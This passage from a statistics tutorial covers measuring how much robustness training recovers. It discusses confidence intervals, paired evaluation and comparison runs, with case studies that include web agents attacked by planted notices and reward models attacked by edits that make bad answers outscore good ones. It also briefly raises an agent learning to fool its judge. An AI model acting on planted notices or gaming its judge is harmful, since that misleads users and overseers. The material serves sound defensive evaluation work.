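| 2 | 88 | 89.2 | 85 | −107% to 227% | excludes no value |

Halving the drop roughly doubles the standard error of the recovered share. To bring that error back to 4 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 11,000 items per score at a drop of 10 points, and about 226,000 at a drop of 2.

With 500 items per score, the formula gives a standard error of about 460 points for task 2. The mean of the two ratios has a standard error of about 230 points, so the −170% is mostly noise. The standard error for the ratio of the sums is only about 5 points.

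### Fieller's interval and the bootstrap

The straight-line approximation fails when the drop itself is uncertain, as the lower rows of the table show. A method due to the statistician E. C. Fieller avoids dividing by the drop:

1. Pick a candidate value r. If the true recovered fraction were r, the modified model's attacked score would be (1 − r)A_d + rC_d.
2. Subtract this from the measured A_m. The difference has the variance Var(A_m) + (1 − r)² Var(A_d) + r² Var(C_d).
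3. Keep r if the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

The values that survive form the 95% interval. In practice, a quadratic equation gives the end points directly.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, turn this into a picture. Plot the drop on the horizontal axis and the gain on the vertical axis. R is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. Draw an ellipse around that point to represent the uncertainty, and then the two lines from the origin that just touch it. Their slopes are the ends of the interval. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, the drop could be zero, the slope has no limit, and the interval becomes unbounded. An ellipse that covers the origin excludes no slope at all, which is what happens in the last row of the table.

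Task 2 gives the strangest result, a Fieller set made up of everything below −77% and everything above 514%. Under attack, the modified model almost certainly does worse than the default model, by 8 points with a margin of about 4.5 either way. But the data don't show whether the attack lowered the default model's score or raised it slightly. If it raised the score, the gain and the drop are both negative and R is a large positive number. An evaluator with this result should report the 8-point loss and leave R out.

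A method must sometimes give unbounded intervals, because according to a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that Franz cites, any method that always gives finite limits can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount. As a working rule, Franz accepts the simpler methods when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. In the table, the 10-point drop meets this rule because it is 4.5 times its standard error, but the 5-point drop does not, because it is only 2.4 times its standard error. If R is reported only when its interval is finite, the reported intervals can contain the true value far less often than the stated confidence level implies.

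The *bootstrap* finds the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The evaluator draws 500 items at random from the 500 tested, allowing repeats, recalculates R, and does this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. This method works better than a formula for scores that are not normally distributed, such as game rewards, but it always gives finite limits, so it fails for small drops just as the straight-line formula does. Hwang's version applies the resampling to the standardised difference in Fieller's method instead of to the ratio, and can give unbounded intervals. In Franz's simulations, it performed as well as Fieller's method unless samples were small. With fewer than 15 observations, all the bootstrap methods gave intervals that were slightly too narrow.

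Resampling whole tasks, with all their cases, keeps the interval from being too narrow, because cases that share a task tend to succeed or fail together. The 629 attacked cases of Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, come from only 97 user tasks.

### Using the same items for every score

Most evaluators test both models on the same items, with and without the attack. The scores are then correlated, and the variance formula for separate sets no longer applies. The correct version is still simple. Write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calculate for every item

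e = a_m − (1 − R) a_d − R c_d

where the small letters are that item's results in the three conditions. The standard error of R is the standard deviation of e divided by √n and by the drop.

Suppose that in the running example the attack makes some right answers wrong but no wrong answers right. Suppose also that, under attack, the modified model gets right every item that the default model still gets right, and no item that the default model gets wrong without the attack. Out of 500 items, the attack then breaks 300, and the modified model gets 180 of those right. R is an ordinary proportion, 180/300, with a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 4. Real results are less tidy, but pairing results by item usually makes R more precise.

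Pairing, which means testing the same items with and without the attack, can help most where the drop is small. Suppose an attack lowers the default model from 90% to 88% because 10 of 500 items go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right. The standard error of the drop is then 0.6 points. With separate sets of items it would be 2.0 points, as large as the drop itself. Evaluators can pair agent runs in the same way, for example by giving a web agent each task once with the attack and once without.

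The bootstrap needs only one change. The evaluator draws items and keeps each item's results together, instead of resampling each score separately.

### A medical statistic with the same weakness

Medical researchers met these difficulties decades ago. A trial of a heart drug may need many years to show whether patients have fewer heart attacks, so researchers would like to use an earlier sign, such as cholesterol, as a stand-in. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much of the drug's effect the stand-in accounts for:

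proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the stand-in) / (total effect)

R has the same form, since it equals 1 − (C_d − A_m) / (C_d − A_d), where the fraction is the share of the performance drop that remains.

Their example is a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years. Coronary heart disease developed in 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug. On the log-odds scale they used, the drug's effect was −0.261, which shrank to −0.131 after adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year. Cholesterol therefore explained 50% of the effect, with a 95% interval of 7% to 591% by Fieller's method.

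The interval is so wide because the total effect was only 2.1 times its standard error. Freedman and colleagues concluded that reasonably precise estimates need an effect of at least four standard errors. They considered a stand-in that explained the whole effect, with adjusted and unadjusted estimates as closely correlated as in the trial. A study with an effect of four standard errors would then have a 92% chance of showing that the stand-in explained more than half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three-quarters. Even at eight standard errors, the chance of showing more than three-quarters would be only 73%. The 10-point drop in the table above is about 4.5 standard errors, and its interval of 18% to 100% is similarly uninformative.

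Freedman (2001) later used simulations to compare Fieller's method with the straight-line approximation, in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*. Fieller's method did better at containing the true value and at detecting a good stand-in. The numerator and denominator of the medical ratio are typically highly correlated, and A_d creates the same kind of correlation in R. Because the medical ratio varies so much, other statisticians have proposed replacements, including the one in *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained*. Versions of the ratio are still used. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* adapts one to data from outside randomised trials and notes that it is undefined when the treatment has no effect.

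### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

All these intervals apply only to two particular models. They account for variation from the choice of test items and, if the evaluator repeats the test, from random choices made during it, such as where an attack starts or which answer a language model samples. An *evaluation seed* is the number that fixes those choices. A *training seed* fixes the random choices made during training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Repeating a test with new evaluation seeds shows how reliable a model's score is, but the evaluator has to train the model again with a new training seed to find out whether the method would work a second time.

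If attacked scores in the running example vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and we treat the default model as fixed, the standard error of R as an estimate of the method's effect rises from 4 to about 9 points. Testing the same model on 50,000 items instead of 500 lowers the standard error only to about 8 points, but averaging five training runs lowers it to about 5.

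Nugent and Deng (2026) encountered and measured this problem in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. They train vision models on computer-generated scenes, and their method, Simple-PAT, searches during training for scenes on which the model performs poorly. In one task, the model estimates which way each point of a curved surface faces, and its score is the average error in degrees on the worst scene the evaluators can find.

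To find that scene, the evaluators ran six search methods against every model, with a million attempts each, and then tried the worst scenes found for each model on all the others. They trained five models with Simple-PAT and five with each of four other methods. Four of the Simple-PAT models had worst errors between 19.1° and 28.3°, but the fifth had 44.3°. Their average worst error was 27°, against 43.4° for the same training with randomly chosen scenes. Because of the one bad run, the difference between Simple-PAT and three of the four other methods was not statistically significant.

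These figures give a rough recovered fraction R if the randomly trained models' median error on ordinary scenes, 0.89°, stands in for the clean score. R is then (43.4 − 27) / (43.4 − 0.89), or 39%. For the individual Simple-PAT models, R ranges from −2% to 57%, so a paper that trained only one model could have reported either extreme.

Nugent and Deng then trained fifteen models with Simple-PAT and repeated the comparison. The average worst error was again 27°, and two of the fifteen models exceeded 40°. This time Simple-PAT was significantly better than all four alternatives (p ≤ 0.002). They also estimated that if the alternatives' worst errors were 1.5 times as large as a method's, such a comparison would detect the difference 33% of the time with five training seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. The original study was therefore more likely than not to miss a real difference of that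 size.

A longer search would not have solved this. The ratio between Simple-PAT and its closest rival changed by less than 1% over the last quarter of the search budget. The failures were also specific to particular training runs. When the evaluators tested the other Simple-PAT models on the scenes that had produced errors above 40°, the average error was only 15.7°. Anyone who plans to use the method should therefore test the model they end up with, because a method with a good average over training runs can still produce a bad model.

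### Equal averages can hide unrestored items

An R of 100% means the modified model under attack gets as many items right as the default model does without an attack, though not necessarily the same items.

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much averaging can hide in work on *benchmark contamination*, where test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Several methods try to suppress the memorised answers and restore the score the model would have had without the leak. Researchers usually judge these methods by the gap between the treated model's average score and that of a clean model, which never saw the questions. But if the treated model still scores too high on half the questions and now scores too low by the same amount on the other half, the gap is zero even though the method hasn't restored the correct score on any question.

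To measure how often this happens, they sampled 50 answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics questions and compared the two models' chances of success on each question. The table gives gaps in percentage points for a Llama-2 model. RailCap is their method.

| | Gap between averages | Average gap per question | The same, with questions grouped by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 32.4 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
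| LNE-blocking | 2.1 | 18.8 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | 7.9 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
| Failing every question | 21.9 | 21.9 | 49.0 |

LNE-blocking looks almost perfect on the averages, with a gap of 2.1 points, only because the 10.4 points of inflated performance it failed to remove are mostly offset by the 8.4 points of genuine performance it destroyed. The last row is a deliberately useless treatment. It still has a smaller average gap per question than no treatment, because the clean model rarely solves most of the questions. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by the clean model's chance of solving them and give every group the same weight.

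The running example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the default model gets 90 of 100 items right, and the attack breaks 60 of those and repairs none. The modified model gets 66 items right under attack, so R is 60% whichever items those are, but the share of broken items restored can be anywhere from 43% to 100%. It is 43% if the 66 include all 40 items that the attack did not break, among them the 10 that the default model never got right, and only 26 of the 60 broken ones. It is 100% if they include all 60 broken items and only 6 of the rest, in which case the modified model fails on at least 24 items that the default model still gets right under attack.

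An evaluator who tested all the models on the same items can resolve this by counting the broken items that the modified model gets right, and the items it gets wrong but the default model gets right under the same attack. Unlike in the contamination study, it is not a problem if the modified model also answers items that the default model never could.

When a model samples its answers, one attempt per item is too few for such counts. Hou and colleagues tested the same clean model twice. With one answer per question, the two results differed by an average of 19 points per question. With 50 answers, the average difference was 4 points.

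## The comparison runs that show what the training did

When evaluators report a recovered fraction, they attribute the whole difference between two attacked scores to the modified training. But the modified model has often been trained for longer or on more data, and either could raise its score. To separate these effects, an evaluator needs further comparison runs, each testing one rival explanation.

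| Comparison run | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Default training with the same extra data and computation | More training of any kind would have helped |
| Training on random changes to the inputs | Any altered inputs would do, without an attacker to choose them |
| An established robust method | The new method adds nothing to what was already available |
| A test with attacks held out of training | The model resists only the attacks it trained on |
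| Each component of the method alone | One component does all the work |

If a comparison model scores A_k under attack, the gain splits into two parts:

A_m − A_d = (A_k − A_d) + (A_m − A_k)

Suppose that in the running example, default training is continued for as long as the modified training, and the resulting model scores 45 under attack. Longer training then explains 15 of the 36 points gained. Of the 60% of the drop that was recovered, 25 percentage points come from training longer and 35 from the step meant to resist attacks.

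### More training on ordinary data

Ghamizi and colleagues surveyed 30 papers, none of which used the strongest attacks. Nine of the papers retrained a model on inputs that their method had generated or selected, but seven of those nine did not check whether the extra training alone would explain the improvement.

To see how much this matters, they trained existing CIFAR-10 models for 40 more epochs, or passes through the data. Some runs replaced half of the training pictures with pictures chosen by a testing method such as neuron coverage. The comparison runs used only the original pictures, or replaced half of them with ordinary augmented copies with altered colours and geometry. The table shows results for the undefended model, which scored 94.8% on clean pictures. The test pictures had natural disturbances such as changed brightness, not attacks, but the calculation is the same.

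| | Accuracy on disturbed pictures | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 57.5 | |
| Pictures chosen by neuron coverage | 62.9 | 14% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 67.2 | 26% |
| Original pictures only | 70.4 | 35% |

The model did worse after training with the pictures chosen by neuron coverage than after the same amount of training without them. If a paper reported only the first two rows, neuron coverage would appear to recover 14% of the performance drop.

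Further ordinary training raised the undefended model's accuracy under RobustBench's standard set of attacks only from 0 to 2.2%. But the same kind of training could explain the whole gain of a model that was already robust. One adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 rose from 66.1% to 67.9% with pictures chosen by neuron coverage, and to 68.0% with the original pictures.

The comparison model can also end up below the starting point. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 49.3% under attack before further training, 30.7% after training on the original pictures and 42.9% after training on the chosen ones. Using the chosen pictures limited the damage by about 12 points, but the model still ended up about 6 points less robust than it was before further training. A paper therefore needs to report the score before further training too.

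Adversarial training searches for an attack on every picture, so it uses more computation than default training over the same number of epochs. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 3 seconds per epoch with default training and 30 seconds with adversarial training. At those speeds, a default run with the same computation as an adversarial run would get ten times as many epochs.

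A study that trains its own default model can at least match the architecture and data exactly, which Bunzel could not always do with published models.

### Random changes

Adversarial training also shows the model a greater variety of inputs than default training. Training on random noise tests whether that variety alone is enough. The next table gives results from the same benchmark. The last column is the average chance that the model still gets a picture that it originally got right when uniform noise of up to 0.12 changes each pixel.

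| Training | Seconds per epoch | Clean | Under attack | Under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 94.85 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| One random change per picture | 3 | 94.17 | 0.0 | 70.5 |
| Several random changes, with most weight on the worst | 61 | 89.91 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Adversarial training | 30 | 83.83 | 46.34 | 94.9 |

Both kinds of random training made the model more resistant to noise, but they recovered none of the loss under attack. Adversarial training recovered 49%. The model trained on several random changes recovered nothing even though each epoch took twice as long as in adversarial training, so extra computation does not explain the 49% either.

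Comparison runs need to be tested with the same strong attack as the method being evaluated. Under a 20-step iterated attack, the model trained on several random changes scored 33.45%, which would have given it a recovered fraction of 35%.

For an agent that reads web pages, a similar comparison would be to train it on pages with harmless notices added. If it improved just as much, it would have learned to cope with clutter rather than with an attacker.

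### An established robust method

Outperforming default training is weak evidence for a method when better alternatives are available. Of the eight papers in the survey for which this comparison was relevant, none compared its method with ordinary adversarial training. In the tests by Ghamizi and colleagues described earlier, adversarial training recovered 39% of the performance drop, but only 25% when examples were chosen by neuron coverage. Three other ways of choosing examples recovered 7% to 21%.

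They repeated this with five models that were already robust. On four of the six models in total, adversarial training without the choosing beat every version that included it. On the other two, the best version with the choosing was ahead by 1.4 and 1.7 points, or 14 and 17 of the 1,000 test pictures.

### Holding out test items and attacks

A model can score well under attack because it trained on the test pictures. Seven of the nine papers that retrained a model tested it on inputs made from the same originals as the retraining data. The effect can be large. The robust WideResNet-28-10 called Gowal 2021 scored 63.4% under attack. After adversarial training on examples chosen using the model's output probabilities, its score fell to 57.6%. When that training included the test pictures, its score rose to 96.2%. Measured against the undefended network of the same architecture, the recovered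 fraction is 61% without the test pictures in training and 101% with them.

Testing a model on attacks left out of its training shows whether its resistance carries over to new ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score texts, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers and guide its training. Their attacker edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one. They trained reward models with four methods, separately and together, and allowed every attack up to 512 rounds of edits. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

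| Trained against | Simple edits to letters and words | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps proposed by another language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| Small changes to the numbers that represent words | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 |
| All four | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

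No model was trained against the swaps in the last column, which are the held-out attack. Training against all four kinds of change cut the success of the first two attacks by about a third and that of the held-out attack by 2%. The held-out attack did become harder, needing an average of 83 edits instead of 49, so the training might have been quite effective against an attacker limited to 60 edits.

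### UAR: comparing with models trained against the same attack

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a low recovered fraction under a held-out attack is ambiguous. The method may transfer badly, or no known training may do much better. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, addressed this with a measure called *Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness*, or UAR:

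UAR = 100 × (sum of A_m over six attack sizes) / (sum of A* over the same sizes)

A* is the best accuracy under attack reached by adversarial training against that same attack. These values are published, so other researchers can calculate a UAR from six tests without training their own models against each attack.

UAR's scale runs from zero accuracy to a specialist's attacked score, while R's runs from the default model's attacked score to its clean score. Suppose the best specialist in the running example scores 72 under the attack. At that single budget, the modified model's UAR is 66/72, or 92, and the default model's is already 30/72, or 42. Subtracting the default model's score from both parts of the ratio shows that the modified training covers (66 − 30) / (72 − 30) = 86% of the distance to the specialist, while R is still 60%.

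Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. The last column shows the average UAR over six attacks that none of these networks had trained on, including image warping and simulated fog and snow.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | UAR, per-pixel attack | Average UAR, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel attack, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
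| Per-pixel attack, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel attack, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Attack with a cap on the overall change, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Increasing the size from 4 to 16 raised the score on the per-pixel attack by 17 points but lowered the average on the unforeseen attacks by about 5. A researcher who tested only the per-pixel attack would have chosen the model that generalises worse. The size-16 model closes 88% of the gap between the default model and the specialists on the attack it was trained against, but only about 27% on the others.

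A model can have a high UAR and still have poor accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best specialist against the largest per-pixel attack scored 23.1%, so a model that matched it would get 100 at that size while misclassifying about three pictures in four. The specialists' accuracy also depends on the training methods of 2019 and on one architecture per dataset, so a better network can score above 100. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) developed the idea into a "competitiveness ratio", which compares a model with the best available model in the same class.

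### Each component alone

The reward models in the earlier table show why a method with several parts needs a run for each part. In that test, no bad answer outscored the good one before the attacker edited it, so the reduction in attack success equals R. Against simple edits, the four single methods achieved reductions of 28%, 21%, 5% and 9%, which add up to 63%, but combining them achieved 33%. The gains overlap because different kinds of training can protect against the same edits.

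Training against several kinds of change together can even work less well than training against one of them. Tamber and colleagues also trained rerankers, which order search results. Training against gradient-guided swaps alone cut that attack's success rate from 97.9% to 88.3%, but training against all four kinds of change cut it only to 94.5%.

Kang and colleagues found a more extreme case. A network trained against a strong per-pixel attack scored 63% under that attack, and another trained against a strong attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes scored 59% under that attack. A network trained against both scored 22% and 16% under the two attacks. It scored 86% and 87% on its training pictures, but this accuracy did not carry over to new pictures.

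### A web agent trained in two stages

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report enough comparison runs to break a recovered fraction into its parts, and their results also show which runs are missing. They trained a web agent built on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to fill in forms using rules and records on the page. The pages come from WebWorld-14B, a model that predicts what a website would show after each action. Another language model judges whether the agent completed the task.

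The first stage trains the agent on a *curriculum*, a supply of tasks that changes as the agent improves:

1. A task-writing model proposes tasks, and the agent tries each one several times.
2. The writer earns a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest for tasks that the agent solves half the time.
3. The agent trains on new tasks from the improved writer.

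The second stage adds an attacker, another language model that writes one notice and chooses when to plant it on a page. The training system replays a run that succeeded without an attacker up to that point, inserts the notice and lets the agent continue. The attacker earns a reward only if the run now fails, so it gets no credit for tasks the agent was already failing. The agent then trains on a mixture of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and tasks without an attacker. Each stage has three rounds.

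Hashmi and colleagues tested with 150 tasks, the three attackers saved during training, and Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that was not used in training. Each attacker could plant one notice per run.

| Tasks completed, in percent | No attacker | Learned attackers | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 |
| After both stages | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 |

These scores lead to very different summaries:

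| | Learned attackers | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop before training, in points | 26.82 | 51.89 |
| Gain under attack, in points | 9.41 | 7.72 |
| Recovered fraction | 35% | 15% |
| Drop reduction | 11% | 2.5% |
| Relative gain | 19.6% | 33.6% |

The paper's abstract reports the 33.6% figure. The agent gained fewer points against Kimi-K3 than against the learned attackers, but its relative gain was larger because Kimi-K3 had pushed the starting score so low. The recovered fraction is smaller against Kimi-K3 than against the learned attackers. The drop reduction is smaller than the recovered fraction because the training also raised the clean score, from which the drop is measured, by 6.44 points. Against Kimi-K3, the trained agent still loses 50.61 points, compared with 51.89 before training.

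Part of the difference between the attackers is that the learned ones often did nothing. They asked to plant a notice in 66.5% to 81.0% of runs, compared with at least 95% for Kimi-K3. In the runs where a learned attacker asked, completion rose from 41.75% to 49.45%. Measured against the same clean score, the recovered fraction is about 23% instead of 35%. The 23% figure is rough because the attackers chose when to act and may have chosen different tasks for the two agents.

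### The stages as comparison runs

Hashmi and colleagues also tested the agent after the curriculum alone and trained another agent with the adversarial stage alone. For reference, they ran Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family, without either stage. Each attacked score in this table is an average over the three learned attackers.

| | Clean | Attacked | Recovered fraction | Drop reduction |
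|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 74.89 | 48.07 | | |
| Curriculum alone | 79.33 | 54.34 | 23% | 7% |
| Adversarial stage alone | 76.67 | 57.04 | 33% | 27% |
| Both stages | 81.33 | 57.48 | 35% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.22 | 56.96 | 33% | 21% |

The curriculum contains no attacks, yet it recovers 23% of the loss. Without this run, a reader would credit the whole 35% recovered by the two stages to training against an attacker. Switching to the larger model recovers almost as much as both stages do, a useful comparison for anyone who could run a larger model instead.

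As it did with some of the image classifiers, drop reduction favours the model with the lower scores, here the adversarial stage alone.

### Shares that do not add up

The two stages recover 23.4% and 33.4% of the performance drop when used separately. These add up to 56.8%, but together they recover 35.1%, so how much credit each stage gets depends on which one the evaluator counts first.

| | Curriculum | Adversarial stage | Total |
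|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the curriculum first | 23.4 | 11.7 | 35.1 |
| Counting the adversarial stage first | 1.6 | 33.4 | 35.1 |
| Average of the two orders | 12.5 | 22.6 | 35.1 |

Financial analysts face the same problem when they divide an investment result among the decisions behind it. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example in which the first feature added gets all the credit and the second gets none. A common solution is the *Shapley value*, which averages each component's contribution over every possible order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that the contributions then still add up to the total and don't depend on any single order. The calculation requires a result for every combination of components, so a training method with three components needs eight models, including the default one.

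The average is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't help developers decide what to build. For a developer who already uses the adversarial stage and is considering adding the curriculum, the relevant figure is 1.6. For one who has neither and can add only one, the relevant comparison is between 23.4 and 33.4.

The gains in clean score, by contrast, are nearly additive. The curriculum alone adds 4.44 points and the adversarial stage alone adds 1.78, for a sum of 6.22, while using both adds 6.44. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the curriculum "buys capability" and the adversarial stage provides robustness. The clean scores support the claim about capability, whichever is added first. The claim about robustness holds when the curriculum is added to the adversarial stage, but the curriculum alone also raises the attacked score by more than 6 points.

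The small shares in the table are uncertain. The 1.6% share corresponds to 0.44 points, or 6 more completed tasks out of 1,350 attempts. After two rounds of the adversarial stage, the agent that had skipped the curriculum was ahead by 0.52 points.

The agent trained with both stages also had six rounds of training, while each single-stage agent had three, and nobody trained a model for six adversarial rounds to match. Skipping the curriculum also changed the tasks in the adversarial stage, because the task writer had not had its own training. The order of the stages in the table is only the order in which they were counted. An agent trained on the adversarial stage before the curriculum might lose some of its resistance during the curriculum.

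Two other runs would help. The first would train the same model with an established defence. Hashmi and colleagues say that SecAlign-style training, which uses a fixed set of planted instructions, would test whether the attacker needs to keep changing. The second would test the curriculum-only agent against Kimi-K3. The adversarially trained agent had already gained 6.67 of its eventual 7.72 points against Kimi-K3 after one round, and the curriculum might account for most of that gain. This test would be cheap, as the attacker and judge cost less than $40 for the four agents that faced Kimi-K3.

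### The same task with and without the attacker

For each version of the agent, Hashmi and colleagues paired a run without an attacker with a run under attack on the same task and with the same evaluation seed. Over 9,449 pairs, the results were:

| | Completed under attack | Failed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without an attacker | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| Failed without an attacker | 5.5% | 16.6% |

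The attackers were trying to stop the agent, so they are unlikely to have helped it in 5.5% of cases. These reverse flips mostly reflect chance, since the agent and the simulated website can behave differently from run to run. Chance must also have caused some of the 29.1%. Subtracting the 5.5% from the 29.1% gives a net loss of 23.6 points, which is the average absolute drop.

Repeated runs without an attacker give a more direct estimate of the role of chance. Of 150 tasks, the untrained agent completed 95 in all three runs, 22 in none, and 33 in only some. If someone picks two of the three runs of a mixed task at random, the first succeeds and the second fails one time in three. Over all tasks, the rate is 33/150 × 1/3, or 7.3%. For the fully trained agent, which had 27 mixed tasks, it is 6.0%. So perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the failures that seem to come from the attack would have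 happened anyway. The true share may be a little lower, because the paired runs used the same seed.

In 13.4% of the flips from success to failure, the agent took exactly the same actions in both runs and only its closing message differed. In some of these cases, the attacker plants a warning, the simulated site responds to the submit click with "Submission blocked", and the agent reports this to the user. It is hard to see what the agent should have done better. Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether tasks remained possible after an attack, so a recovered fraction of 100% may be impossible for any training method. A ceiling like the one in UAR would account for this.

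### One training run, a simulated web and a model as judge

Across three repetitions of the test, the average under attack had a standard deviation of only 0.56 points for both the untrained and the fully trained agent. But each version of the agent comes from a single training run, and another training seed could change the result by much more. The tasks are also less varied than 150 distinct ones would be, since 50 of them are close variants of eight others.

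The simulated website is much easier for the agent than a real browser. When Hashmi and colleagues ran the same tasks in Chromium and had a program check the submitted form, the untrained agent succeeded in 25.56% of cases, compared with 74.89% in the simulation. The curriculum raised the browser success rate to 44.44%, so its benefit is real, and it is four times as large in the browser as in the simulation. They did not test the adversarial stage or any attack in the browser, so the recovered fraction there is unknown.

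The judge also makes mistakes. It accepted two runs in which the agent submitted 10,102 and 8,862 when the right answer was 21,042. On tasks where the agent must find the cheapest option that meets several conditions, the judge accepted at least 40% of runs in the simulation, while none passed the program's check in the browser.

Errors like these leave R unchanged if the judge wrongly accepts the same share f of failed runs in every condition, because each score S becomes (1 − f)S + f, which only shifts and rescales the scores. R does change if the judge errs more often in some conditions than in others. That could happen here, because the judge also reads the planted text. The agent also trained on this judge's verdicts, so it may have learned to produce runs that the judge wrongly accepts. The browser results make it unlikely that this explains all of the curriculum's measured effect,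 but no such check exists for the adversarial stage.

### What to report with a recovered fraction

The right-hand column gives the details for the web agent.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| All four scores and the formula | 74.89, 48.07, 81.33 and 57.48; (A_m − A_d) / (C_d − A_d) = 35% |
| How the two models' training differs | The same 4B model before and after six more rounds; no run with equal computation |
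| The attack, its budget and whether training used it | One planted notice per run; three attackers from training (35%) and one from outside (15%) |
| Results of the comparison runs | Curriculum alone 23%, adversarial stage alone 33%; no established defence |
| What counts as success, and who decides | Task completed, according to a language model that watches a simulated website |
| Number of test items, test runs and training runs | 150 tasks; three test runs, or two for the outside attacker; one training run |
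| Changes on the same items | 29.1% lost under attack and 5.5% gained, over all versions of the agent |
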